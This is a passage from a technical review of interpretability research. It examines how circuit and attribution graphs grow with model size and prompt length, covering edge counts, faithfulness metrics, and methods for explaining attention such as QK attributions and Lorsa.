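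- An MLP layer can read the same components as the heads beside it, and also those H heads, which run just before it. All the MLP layers together have (H + 1)[L + L(L − 1)/2] incoming edges.
- The output can read the embeddings and every component, which adds 1 + (H + 1)L.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the three groups contain 31,320, 1,014 and 157 edges, or 32,491 in total. Nearly all of them end at heads. Each head has three inputs, and each input can receive output from about half of the other heads on average, so the total in a large model is close to 1.5(LH)², where LH is the model's total number of heads.

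The formula reproduces all four edge counts that Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, give for the models they studied:

| Model | Parameters | Layers × heads per layer | Total heads | Edges | 1.5(LH)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 × 12 | 144 | 32,491 | 31,104 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 1 billion | 16 × 32 | 512 | 386,713 | 393,216 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 × 25 | 1,200 | 2,235,025 | 2,160,000 |
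| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 1,592,881 | 1,572,864 |

The number of edges grows with the square of the number of heads. A model with 100 layers of 100 heads each would have about 150 million edges. Making a model's vectors longer adds parameters to every component but adds no components, so the graph stays the same. GPT-2 XL has less than a fifth of Llama-3-8B's parameters but 40% more edges, because it has more heads.

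The count also depends on conventions, so edge counts from two papers are comparable only if both papers divide the model in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied EleutherAI's open Pythia models and treated each head's queries, keys and values as a single input. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP of a layer also run in parallel, so there are no edges between them. Pythia-160M has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, but by this count it has only 11,467 edges.

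### Circuits in larger Pythia models

EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the same data at many sizes, so researchers often use them to study scale. In an early study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used gradients to estimate how much each edge matters, then searched for the smallest set of top-scoring edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task.

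The number of nodes in these circuits rose with model size. The correlation was 0.9 for completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, 0.72 for both indirect object identification and matching a verb to its subject, and 0.6 for choosing the pronoun that fits a name. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, so a correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 could easily be a coincidence. Tigges and colleagues also averaged each model's node count over all its training checkpoints, including the earliest ones, where the model can't yet do the task and they consider the circuits generally meaningless.

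However, they found the same algorithm in models of different sizes. From 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the models identified the indirect object with name mover heads, S-inhibition heads and copy-suppression heads. The differences were small; for example, the 160-million-parameter model's circuit had no duplicate token heads. A circuit can therefore gain heads without gaining steps, and the explanation hardly changes if the sentence that described three heads can also describe ten.

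Bayat Makou and colleagues counted the edges in circuits for copying from a repeated sequence. The prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the sixth. To find the circuits, they used the automated method of Conmy and colleagues, which tests edges one at a time. It replaces the edge's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, here one without the repetition, and discards the edge if the model's output changes by less than a set threshold.

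They measured faithfulness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's probabilities for the next token and the circuit's. This divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. They extracted 15 circuits from each model, varying how common the words were. On average, the circuits contained 30.9% of the edges in Pythia-70M and 2.8% in Pythia-1.4B.

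The absolute numbers moved in the opposite direction. The table shows one circuit per model, from the set of prompts that Bayat Makou and colleagues used to choose their thresholds. The last column gives each circuit's size when the threshold is the same for all five models.

| Model | Heads | Edges in whole graph | Edges in circuit | Share | KL divergence | Edges in circuit, same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
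| Pythia-70M | 48 | 1,324 | 436 | 32.9% | 0.238 | 590 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 11,467 | 1,396 | 12.2% | 0.284 | 1,396 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 80,581 | 3,444 | 4.3% | 0.285 | 2,073 |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 10,009 | 939 | 9.4% | 0.485 | 1,425 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 80,581 | 2,097 | 2.6% | 0.499 | 2,097 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the whole graph grew by a factor of 61 and the circuit by a factor of 4.8, so the circuit's share of the graph fell.

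The largest circuit belongs to Pythia-410M, but circuit size depends partly on how the researchers chose the thresholds. For each model, they kept the candidates that preserved at least 80% of its accuracy, had a KL divergence below 0.5 and fell within the size they expected for that model. A person then picked one. The reported sizes therefore partly reflect what the researchers expected. The circuit for Pythia-1.4B is smaller, but its threshold was looser and it matches its model less closely.

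Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested each model at the next higher and next lower thresholds, and 0.00063 was among the three thresholds for every model. At that threshold, circuit size correlates with the number of heads. The model with 48 heads has a circuit of 590 edges, the two with 128 and 144 heads have circuits of about 1,400, and the two with 384 heads have circuits of about 2,100. The circuit therefore grows 3.6-fold as the number of heads grows eightfold. The two models with 384 heads have circuits that differ by only 24 edges, although one model has more than three times as many parameters as the other.

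This is the cleanest comparison in these studies, though it covers only one task and one circuit per model. The search also used fewer examples for larger models, from 256 prompts for the smallest down to 64 for the largest. Circuits found with the same threshold may also differ in faithfulness, because small changes from many discarded edges can add up. Pythia-70M is a poor starting point for a trend because it gets only about 62% of the prompts right.

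### Circuits of only a few heads

Other studies report far smaller circuits in models of similar size. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for induction, which is the continuation of a repeated pattern. Each prompt was a sequence of random tokens in which a pair A B occurred once and A returned at the end, so the correct next token was B. Xu counted a head as part of the circuit if it attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as to an average position. Xu then zeroed the output of these heads and compared the damage with that from zeroing random heads in the same layers.

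In models from 124 million to 1 billion active parameters, removing a handful of attention heads destroyed the behaviour. In one test on the 124-million-parameter model, zeroing six heads cut accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, whereas zeroing random heads cut it only to 10.6%. Xu concludes that circuits for specific abilities stay at 3 to 11 heads as the total number of heads grows.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The number of heads that pass depends on the cut-off. In Pythia-1B, 3 heads pass at 50 times the average, 6 at 30 times and 11 at 10 times, so a single model spans the whole range. The billion-parameter models also started with an accuracy of only 1% to 4.8% on these prompts, so they had little accuracy to lose. Pythia-1B also has fewer heads in total (128) than the 124-million-parameter model (144), so comparing the two can't show what happens when the number of heads rises.

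Xu also reports that 17% to 19% of heads do recognisable specialised work in three models with 124 to 410 million parameters. But Xu classified only the 30 highest-ranked of 144 heads in the smaller models and the top 80 of 384 in the largest, so the share could not have exceeded 20.8% in any of them. When Xu instead counted heads that attend to the induction target more than chance would explain, the share in the billion-parameter models ranged from 4.7% to 27.3%. Xu therefore limits the claim of a constant share to models of one family and similar scale.

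Xu's circuit for Pythia-1B has 3 to 6 heads, while Bayat Makou and colleagues found a circuit of 939 edges in the same model for a similar copying task. The results are compatible because Xu looked for the heads that the behaviour requires, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the connections that are enough to reproduce it when everything else carries corrupted values. An engineer can use a short list of required heads to decide where to intervene, but the list leaves out most of what a diagram of the mechanism would have to contain.

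### Does the design of attention matter more than size?

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that larger models need not be harder to analyse, and that the type of attention predicts a circuit's spread better than parameter count does. In standard attention, which Pythia uses, each head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models use, several heads share one set of keys and values but keep separate queries. Developers adopted this design because it saves memory when a model runs.

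Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, in greedy order, and counted the removals needed to cause 80% damage to a behaviour. The three behaviours were identifying the indirect object, continuing a repeated pattern and recalling facts that all models in the same family had learned.

| Model | Attention | Indirect object | Repeated pattern | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | standard | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
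| Pythia-1.4B | standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | grouped | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The numbers are evidence against the idea that behaviours always spread over more heads as models grow. Within each family, the number of heads that had to be removed to break a behaviour does not rise steadily with model size, apart from a modest rise for repeated patterns. (Pythia-160M cannot continue such patterns, so its entry in that column means little.) Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are about the same size, yet breaking factual recall took 50 removals in one and a single removal in the other.

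The evidence for the claim about attention is weaker. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, and that only a matched pair of models, one trained with grouped queries and one without, could isolate the effect. Disabling one set of keys and values also disrupts more heads in Qwen2.5, because six or seven heads share each set.

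The count also depends heavily on which facts are tested. When Venkatesh tested Pythia-6.9B on all the facts it could recall, including harder ones, the count fell from 93 heads to 4. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the paper gives two different figures for the number of removals that break factual recall, one and eight.

The location of the damage is another reason for caution. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical heads for identifying the indirect object and for recalling facts are both in the first layer, and everything later in the model builds on that layer's output. A head there could carry a compact circuit for each task, as Venkatesh believes, or nearly all processing could rely on it. Venkatesh checked that removing a random head from a middle layer does no harm, but that result is consistent with both possibilities. As with Xu's induction heads, the number of critical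 heads shows how easily a behaviour breaks, and a diagram of how Qwen2.5 recalls a fact could still need a great many nodes.

### Five thousand edges for one question

The tasks discussed so far are artificial, and each circuit covers many prompts of the same kind. Wu and Barez instead looked for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question, including multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Their nodes are the model's own attention heads and MLP layers.

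They compare three runs: the full model on the question, the full model on a corrupted version, and the circuit on the question, with every edge outside the circuit set to its value from the corrupted version. For multiple-choice questions, the corrupted version keeps the answer options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" In each run, they measure performance as the logit of the correct option minus the average logit of the wrong ones. The results are F for the full model, K for the corrupted run and C for the circuit.

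The usual measure of faithfulness, the normalised faithfulness score, is

NFS = (C − K) / (F − K).

The score is 0 if the circuit does no better than the corrupted run and 1 if it matches the full model. With F = 4 for the full model, K = 1 for the corrupted run and C = 2.8 for the circuit, the score is (2.8 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.6. But the score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and on real questions it often does. In one reported example, which uses probabilities instead of logits, F was −0.04, K was −0.16 and C was 0.10. Because F and K are so close, the score is 2.15, although the circuit behaves quite differently from the model.

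Wu and Barez therefore introduced normalised deviation faithfulness:

NDF = 1 − min(|F − C| / |F − K|, 1).

This measures how far the circuit is from the model in either direction and always lies between 0 and 1. In the example with F = 4, a circuit that scores 2.8 and one that scores 5.2 both get 0.6, because both are 1.2 away from 4. The circuit that scored 2.15 on the older measure gets 0.

A standard method estimates each edge's importance from gradients and keeps the top-scoring edges, but it worked badly on single questions. The researchers then had a language model rephrase each question nine times, built a circuit from each of the ten versions, and kept the circuit that did best on the original question. In Llama-3.2-1B, the best circuits with 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the total, had an average NDF of 0.6. The standard method needed about 200,000 edges, more than half of the total, to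 do as well.

The contrast was even greater in Llama-3-8B. Circuits of 5,000 edges, or 0.3% of the total, reached an NDF of 0.4 on average, while the standard method did not reach that level with 300,000. This is strong evidence that a circuit's large size may reflect the search method more than the model. Someone who had tried only the standard method would have concluded that the computation involves hundreds of thousands of connections.

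Still, a score of 0.4 leaves most of the gap between the model's and the circuit's behaviour unexplained, and some of the score is due to chance. On multiple-choice questions in the smaller Llama model, randomly chosen circuits typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and the best of ten stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. The 1.59 million edges outside the 5,000-edge circuit also still carry activity from the corrupted prompt, which includes the answer options and the format, so the circuit only has to supply what depends on the question.

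Circuits with 5,000 edges had a faithfulness of 0.6 in the smaller model and 0.4 in the larger one, though the larger model was tested on fewer kinds of task. Either the larger model needs more edges for the same faithfulness, or its circuits are harder to find. A reader who spent a minute on each of the 5,000 edges would need more than 80 hours for a single multiple-choice question.

Wu and Barez also use sparse autoencoders to label what passes through the components of a finished circuit. In one example, they took a 100-edge circuit from GPT-2 small for the prompt "The doctor said that", which has six tokens by their count, and listed the five most active features at each token for each component. Each node can therefore have up to 30 listed features, and a diagram with coarse nodes stays small partly because it leaves out this detail.

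### Feature graphs grow with the prompt

The nodes in an attribution graph are features, and their number depends on the prompt, unlike in the component graphs above, where each head counts once however long the prompt is. With the largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features are active at each token, so a 20-token prompt has about 20 × 235 = 4,700 feature nodes. A set of *n* nodes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 4,700 nodes form about 11 million pairs.

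A feature can directly influence another only if it is in an earlier layer and at the same token or an earlier one. If the features are spread evenly over tokens and layers, about half of the pairs meet this condition, which leaves between 5 and 6 million possible edges.

Doubling the length of the prompt doubles the nodes and quadruples the pairs:

| Tokens in prompt | Feature nodes | Pairs of nodes |
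|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,700 | 11 million |
| 100 | 23,500 | 276 million |
| 1,000 | 235,000 | 27.6 billion |

On the prompts that Ameisen and colleagues studied, pruning typically kept a tenth of the nodes. At that rate, the graph for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, or a page or two of text, would still have 23,500 nodes after pruning.

For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can avoid building the full graph. They start at the output, compute the edges into the nodes that seem most influential so far, and stop once they have explored a set number of nodes. Anything unexplored counts as error. This limits the size of the graph, but as the prompt gets longer, more of the computation can be left out. Hanna and Ameisen's study of planning used a limit of 7,500 feature nodes, which would cover every active feature in only about 32 tokens if each token had as many active features as in Haiku.

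### The number of active features is partly a choice

The smaller model, 18L, had 88 features per token, compared with 235 in Haiku. A 20-token prompt in 18L would then have 1,760 feature nodes and 1.5 million pairs, about a seventh as many pairs as in Haiku.

But the two figures don't show how feature graphs grow with the model, because researchers influence the number of active features through the sparsity penalty in training. When Ameisen and colleagues trained larger dictionaries for Haiku with the same penalty, more features were active at each token, so they raised the penalty as the dictionary grew. They aimed for active features in the low hundreds per token because early experiments suggested that this made the graphs interpretable.

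Keeping the graph small increases the error, and the dictionary for Haiku already had nearly twice the error of the one for 18L. A fair comparison would hold that error constant and count the features each model needs to reach it. Because the penalty and the dictionary size both changed, we cannot tell how much of the difference between 88 and 235 comes from the models.

### Larger dictionaries split features

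The other way to reduce the error is to make the dictionary larger. As a dictionary grows, several narrower features tend to replace one that stood for a broad category, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a small dictionary's single feature for a word might become separate features for that word in different kinds of text.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether Haiku's dictionary had a general "say during" feature, which would be active whenever the model is about to write that word. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Each feature responded to only some of the prompts, and the features appeared to become less general as the dictionary grew.

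Each narrow feature may still have a clear meaning, such as one kind of context where "during" fits. Splitting adds nodes to a prompt's graph when several variants are active together, as with the three "Digital" features in the acronym example, but not when a single narrow feature replaces the broad one. It causes a bigger problem when a reader moves to another prompt, where different features may play the same role. The reader then has to learn new nodes, even though the model may be doing much the same thing.

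Splitting can also cause feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a broader one should cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. A diagram that labeled this node "American city" would be wrong about the two cities people are most likely to test.

In their work on arithmetic, they tested 18L on the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and found 2,931 features active often enough to include in a general map. These features form about 4.3 million pairs, even though addition is a narrow skill and 18L is a small model. The map was still useful, because most of its connections made sense once the researchers could see which sums each feature responds to.

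A smaller dictionary would give fewer, more general features to learn, but it would capture less of what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this tradeoff by grouping features into supernodes by hand, which they think probably loses information.

### Beyond eight billion parameters

For a larger transformer of the same design, the size of the component graph can be calculated from the number of layers and heads. In a mixture-of-experts model, the size also depends on what counts as a node, because each layer has many alternative MLP blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. OLMoE, one of the models Xu tested, has 64 such blocks per layer and uses 8 at a time. Treating each block as a node would make the graph much larger than treating all 64 as a single node.

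Among the studies that searched for circuits able to reproduce a behaviour, the comparison by Tigges and colleagues stops at 2.8 billion parameters and the one by Bayat Makou and colleagues at 1.4 billion. Tigges and colleagues also tested how well Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B performed the tasks, but left both out of the circuit search because of the computation required. Wu and Barez reached 8 billion, but only for multiplication problems and astronomy questions. Anthropic has not published the number of parameters in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, so its graphs cannot be placed on a curve of graph size against model size.

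The evidence is also limited to simple tasks. Comparing a model of 70 million parameters with one of several billion requires a task that both can do, such as copying a word or choosing between "is" and "are". A circuit for such a task might stay small in a model of any size because the task requires so little. Tigges and colleagues expect that trends may differ for more complex tasks, which small models cannot solve and which can be solved in more ways. None of these studies measured how large a circuit becomes when a frontier model writes a program or processes a document of many thousands of tokens.

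## What do the diagrams leave out about attention and suppressed features?

An attribution graph can have few nodes and still omit the step that a reader most wants explained, usually because attention is frozen. Ameisen and colleagues hold each head's attention pattern fixed, so their graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. This omission matters little when the interesting computation happens in the MLP layers, and they concentrated on such cases. But they also found many prompts for which it made their graphs "essentially useless", and they worked through two of those prompts.

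### Two prompts on which attention does the work

In one prompt, the writer describes visiting a beloved Aunt Sally, and the text ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku adds "Sally". In the graph, strong edges run from features on the first "Sally" directly to the output and to features that promote the word. The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt. But "visiting" and "sad" were in the prompt too, and the graph doesn't show why the model drew on "Sally" instead of another word.

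The likely explanation is induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models. One head would mark "Sally" as the word after "Aunt", and a later head, at the second "Aunt", would attend to the marked word. Ameisen and colleagues grant that the case might count as "a kind of regression", because the older work could explain this and the newer graph cannot.

The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to features on the "B" in the list and to a feature active on tokens following "(b)". It does not show how the model identified B as the correct option.

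A reader who knows about induction heads can fill the gap in the Aunt Sally example, but cannot do the same for the multiple-choice exam question. Ameisen and colleagues looked further and found three features that are active on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features matter for the answer. They hypothesized that the model attends from the last token to the option marked as correct and copies its letter. They also noted that the model might instead tag "B" and "1945" with a shared label and use that label to attend directly to the letter. The graph does not show which explanation is right, because both mechanisms work through attention.

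### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a repair. It rests on a property of the QK circuit. Before a head decides how to spread its attention, it gives every earlier position a score. For a query position *q* and a key position *k*, the score is

score(q, k) = x(q)ᵀ W x(k),

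where x(q) and x(k) are the residual stream at the two positions and W is a single matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The formula is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other stays fixed.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a sum of features, plus a constant bias and an error. Putting these sums into the formula and multiplying out gives

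score(q, k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ(q) × aⱼ(k) × (fᵢᵀ W fⱼ) + terms with a bias or an error,

where aᵢ(q) is the activation of feature *i* at the query position and fᵢ is that feature's direction. Each term belongs to one pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. Kamath and colleagues call the terms QK attributions. They add up exactly to the score, so a researcher can sort them by size and read off which pairs drew the head's attention.

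Suppose one feature is active at the query position, with an activation of 3, and two are active at the key position, with activations of 4 and 1. If the head's matrix gives the two query-key pairs weights of 0.5 and −0.2, they contribute 3 × 4 × 0.5 = 6 and 3 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.6. The score is their sum, 5.4, and the first pair affects it far more than the second.

Many current models encode token positions with rotary embeddings. These change the query and key weights according to position, so the attention score also depends on positional information that no feature in the residual stream carries. Kamath and colleagues expect the method to extend to these models.

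### Finding the heads behind an edge

Knowing why a head attended to a token is useful only if one also knows what the head contributed. An edge in the original graphs sums over every route from one feature to another, including routes through several heads in a row. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two features. With 12 heads per layer, a signal can cross each layer in 13 ways, through one of the heads or straight along the residual stream. There are therefore 2,197 routes across three layers and almost five million across six, before counting the different tokens the signal might pass through.

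Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing features at every layer of the residual stream and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. No edge can then pass through more than one head in succession. Each edge has a part that goes through the MLP layer, a part that stays in the residual stream and a part that goes through attention. The attention part is a sum over heads, and the share of head *h* is its head loading:

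a(s) × a(t) × (v(t)ᵀ O V v(s)) × attention(s, t).

Here a(s) and a(t) are the activations of the source and target features, v(s) and v(t) are their directions, O and V are the head's output and value matrices, and the last factor is the attention that the head pays from the target's position to the source's. The original method takes this attention as given. With QK attributions, a researcher can pick an edge, see which heads carry it, and see which feature pairs contribute to each head's attention score.

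### What the repaired graphs revealed

In the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carries "Sally" to the end. These heads score a token higher if it is a name, and higher still if it is the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only in the key computations of the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. Haiku then produced generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally", because it could no longer find the specific name but still had the information that the answer should be an aunt's name.

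They suspect they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

Attention heads carry "Aunt" to the next token, "Sally", mainly because a "first name" feature on "Sally" matches a feature for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". So the induction in Haiku involves more than matching identical tokens. This account is partial because Kamath and colleagues ignored position. In a text with several aunts, the model would presumably need to find the most recent title.

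A single pair of features can't explain the attention in a variant where the aunt is Mary Sue and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". A query-side feature for "Mary" matches a key-side feature for the token after "Mary". Separately, query-side and key-side features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. Pairs that mix these two kinds of feature contribute little. The query-side bias also contributes, since it favours names whatever the current token is. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification.

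Haiku also completes a French sentence that asks for the opposite of "petit" with "grand". The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features but did not show what turned one into the other. Head loadings showed that these edges ran through a limited group of heads that seem to invert meaning. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed "opposite" features on the query side, Haiku moved towards "petit" and synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

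In the question about World War II, the important heads pair a query-side feature that signals the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question with a key-side "correct answer" feature. The query-side bias also favours correct answers, so the heads tend to attend to them in any context, and more strongly when the model is about to choose one. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B, and in some runs also added them to A or C. They report that the experiments support this mechanism.

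That explains how the model found the option it had already marked as correct, but how it identified 1945 as correct is still largely unknown. The graph suggests that the mark comes from combining features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the end of the war in the question. Beyond that, error nodes hide the inputs that come from other tokens.

When Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku to say yes or no to whether a banana is yellow, they surprisingly found no clear sign that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question. In the graph for "yellow", features on "banana" excite a feature for plausible properties of things, while in the graph for the same question about "red", features on "banana" excite one for discordant statements. The features on "banana" differ somewhat between the two graphs, but not in a way that explains the opposite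 results.

The difference lies in two groups of attention heads. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and discordance heads do so when they clash. On the "yellow" prompt, the researchers added a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one in the queries of both groups. Attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The model apparently uses a feature for numbers five apart to test whether 23 fits, again without computing the answer first.

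This case is the best argument for recording attention heads on edges. Two of the original graphs could show nearly the same nodes leading to opposite conclusions, and a reader could not tell why from the nodes and arrows alone. The interventions add evidence for the explanation beyond the scores, since changing the inputs to attention was enough to change the answer.

### What the repair costs

The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of active features. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, one head's attention score between them has 10,000 pairs, and with 200 features it has 40,000. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, counting each token with itself, and every head has its own scores for all of them. Researchers look at only the few heads and positions that matter for an edge, but they need the rest of the graph to identify them.

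One way to shorten the list is to group features that a head treats alike. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits a head's query-key space into a few interpretable, low-dimensional parts. High attention scores arise when the query and key line up within one of these parts, so a reader can consider a handful of parts instead of thousands of feature pairs.

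To explain attention, Kamath and colleagues in effect gave up some accuracy about the MLP layers. They used residual-stream autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders, which had made the step through an MLP layer linear. The effect of one feature on another through an MLP layer is therefore again an estimate from gradients, which may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt at hand. They had tried two alternatives that keep the transcoders, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

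A score also doesn't determine how much attention a position gets. A head passes its scores through a softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the positions share a fixed amount of attention. If the position that scored 5.4 in the example above has only one rival, and that rival scores 3.4, the first position gets 88% of the attention. If the rival scores 7.4, the first position gets 12%, although none of its own feature pairs has changed. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores of all the rivals, including the pairs that lower them, but a person has to search those lists to find why the head didn't attend to the other tokens.

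The problem was still open in May 2026, when *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presented a tool for exploring attention heads. A head could implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is there, otherwise to B" simply by scoring A higher than B. Luger and colleagues say they would not see such a rule because they study one pair of tokens at a time.

A correct explanation of one prompt may reveal little about an attention head's overall behavior. One early head in Haiku attends from the second part of a year to the first, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776. QK attributions on single examples correctly pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the other three digits, which suggests a rule that covers 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried every year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit the attributions had not indicated. The head also links parts of long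 words and one line break to another.

The head that selects answers is broader in a different way. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text is a multiple-choice question. In sentiment classification and dialogue it behaves similarly: the query side matches content that the model has marked as relevant, and the OV circuit copies it. Luger and colleagues lean towards the view that the head has a single general behaviour, but they cannot state it precisely enough to test it across the data. The label "selects the correct answer" is therefore too narrow for the head, although it fits the one prompt.

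Researchers do not always do the extra work of accounting for attention. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, froze it in their 2026 study of planning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) still describes attention routing as outside what the original graphs explain.

### Turning attention into nodes

Kamath and colleagues attach information about heads to the edges. A more ambitious plan is to extend the transcoder approach from MLP layers to attention. This would replace each layer's few heads with a large dictionary of simpler units that can appear as nodes.

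Some evidence suggests that heads are the wrong units. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, each head had a clear role, but other heads do several unrelated jobs, and one job may be spread over several heads, a possibility researchers call attention superposition. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this with multi-token transcoders, whose features can each move between tokens through any mixture of a layer's heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features looked less coherent.

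These features inherit the original model's attention patterns, so they show what information moves between which tokens, but not why. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried to learn the patterns too, using pairs of query and key features in which each feature interacts only with its match. This would have avoided the quadratic growth in pairs. But they struggled to match the real patterns with a reasonable number of active features, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of what the dictionary reproduced, regardless of its size.

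He, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. A Lorsa layer is trained to predict an attention layer's output from its input. It has thousands of heads, each of which reads a single direction at earlier positions and writes a single direction at the current one. Only the most active heads at each token contribute to the output. Unlike the features of a multi-token transcoder, Lorsa heads have QK circuits of their own, each shared by a group of heads.

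| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Separate QK circuits per layer | Lorsa heads active per token and layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 96 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 256 | 128 |

Many Lorsa heads have recognisable functions. In Pythia-160M, He et al. recovered induction, name-mover and copy-suppression heads, often in narrower versions, such as induction for last names. In an automated test of how well verbal explanations fit, Lorsa heads scored higher than sparse autoencoder features in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. For "36 + 62 =", Llama-3.1-8B used three Lorsa heads to fetch each number. Of the three for 36, one responds to first numbers from 27 to 43, another to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 meets all three conditions.

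The QK side is again the weak point. Simplifying the QK circuits reduced performance, so He and colleagues kept them at full size and shared each one among 64 or 128 heads. They are unsure whether heads that share a circuit can be understood separately. Their early attempts also failed to find Lorsa heads whose queries or keys depend on the output of earlier Lorsa heads, which is the kind of dependence involved in the two-step mechanism behind "Aunt Sally".

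Most Lorsa heads were never active, which wastes much of the computation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes part of this waste to how the heads are initialized. It reports that initializing each group of Lorsa heads within the directions that the original head uses sharply reduces the number of dead parameters and improves the reconstruction.

Researchers also disagree about how common attention superposition is. He and colleagues report that about a quarter of their units are spread over several original heads. Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed case in a real language model, but their standard is stricter, requiring a behaviour that makes no sense in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. An example from He and colleagues, a Lorsa head for repeating "you", would not meet this standard because both original heads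 it draws on are already recognisable as induction heads.

In February 2026, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models, according to its package page, *Llamascopium*. Both the MLP layers and the attention layers then have sparse units that can serve as nodes. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could generate graphs with these nodes for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and illustrated them with the prompt about Dallas and Austin. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes the interface, where triangles stand for attention units and circles for transcoder features. Clicking a triangle shows the query and key features, singly and in pairs, that contributed most to its attention.

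A reader can therefore look for the cause of any attention step within the graph. Neither description gives figures for how closely the graphs match the model or how large they become. Including these causes makes the diagram much bigger, as the settings used by He and colleagues indicate. With 64 active units in each of 12 layers, Pythia-160M has 768 attention units per token, or 15,360 for a 20-token prompt before pruning. Llama-3.1-8B, with 128 in each of 32 layers, has 4,096 per token.

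Some of those nodes may be artefacts of the method. Luger and colleagues point out that a real head can copy any word, but when each unit can write only one direction, copying is split across many units. A reader would then see many narrow copying nodes where a single broader one would explain more.

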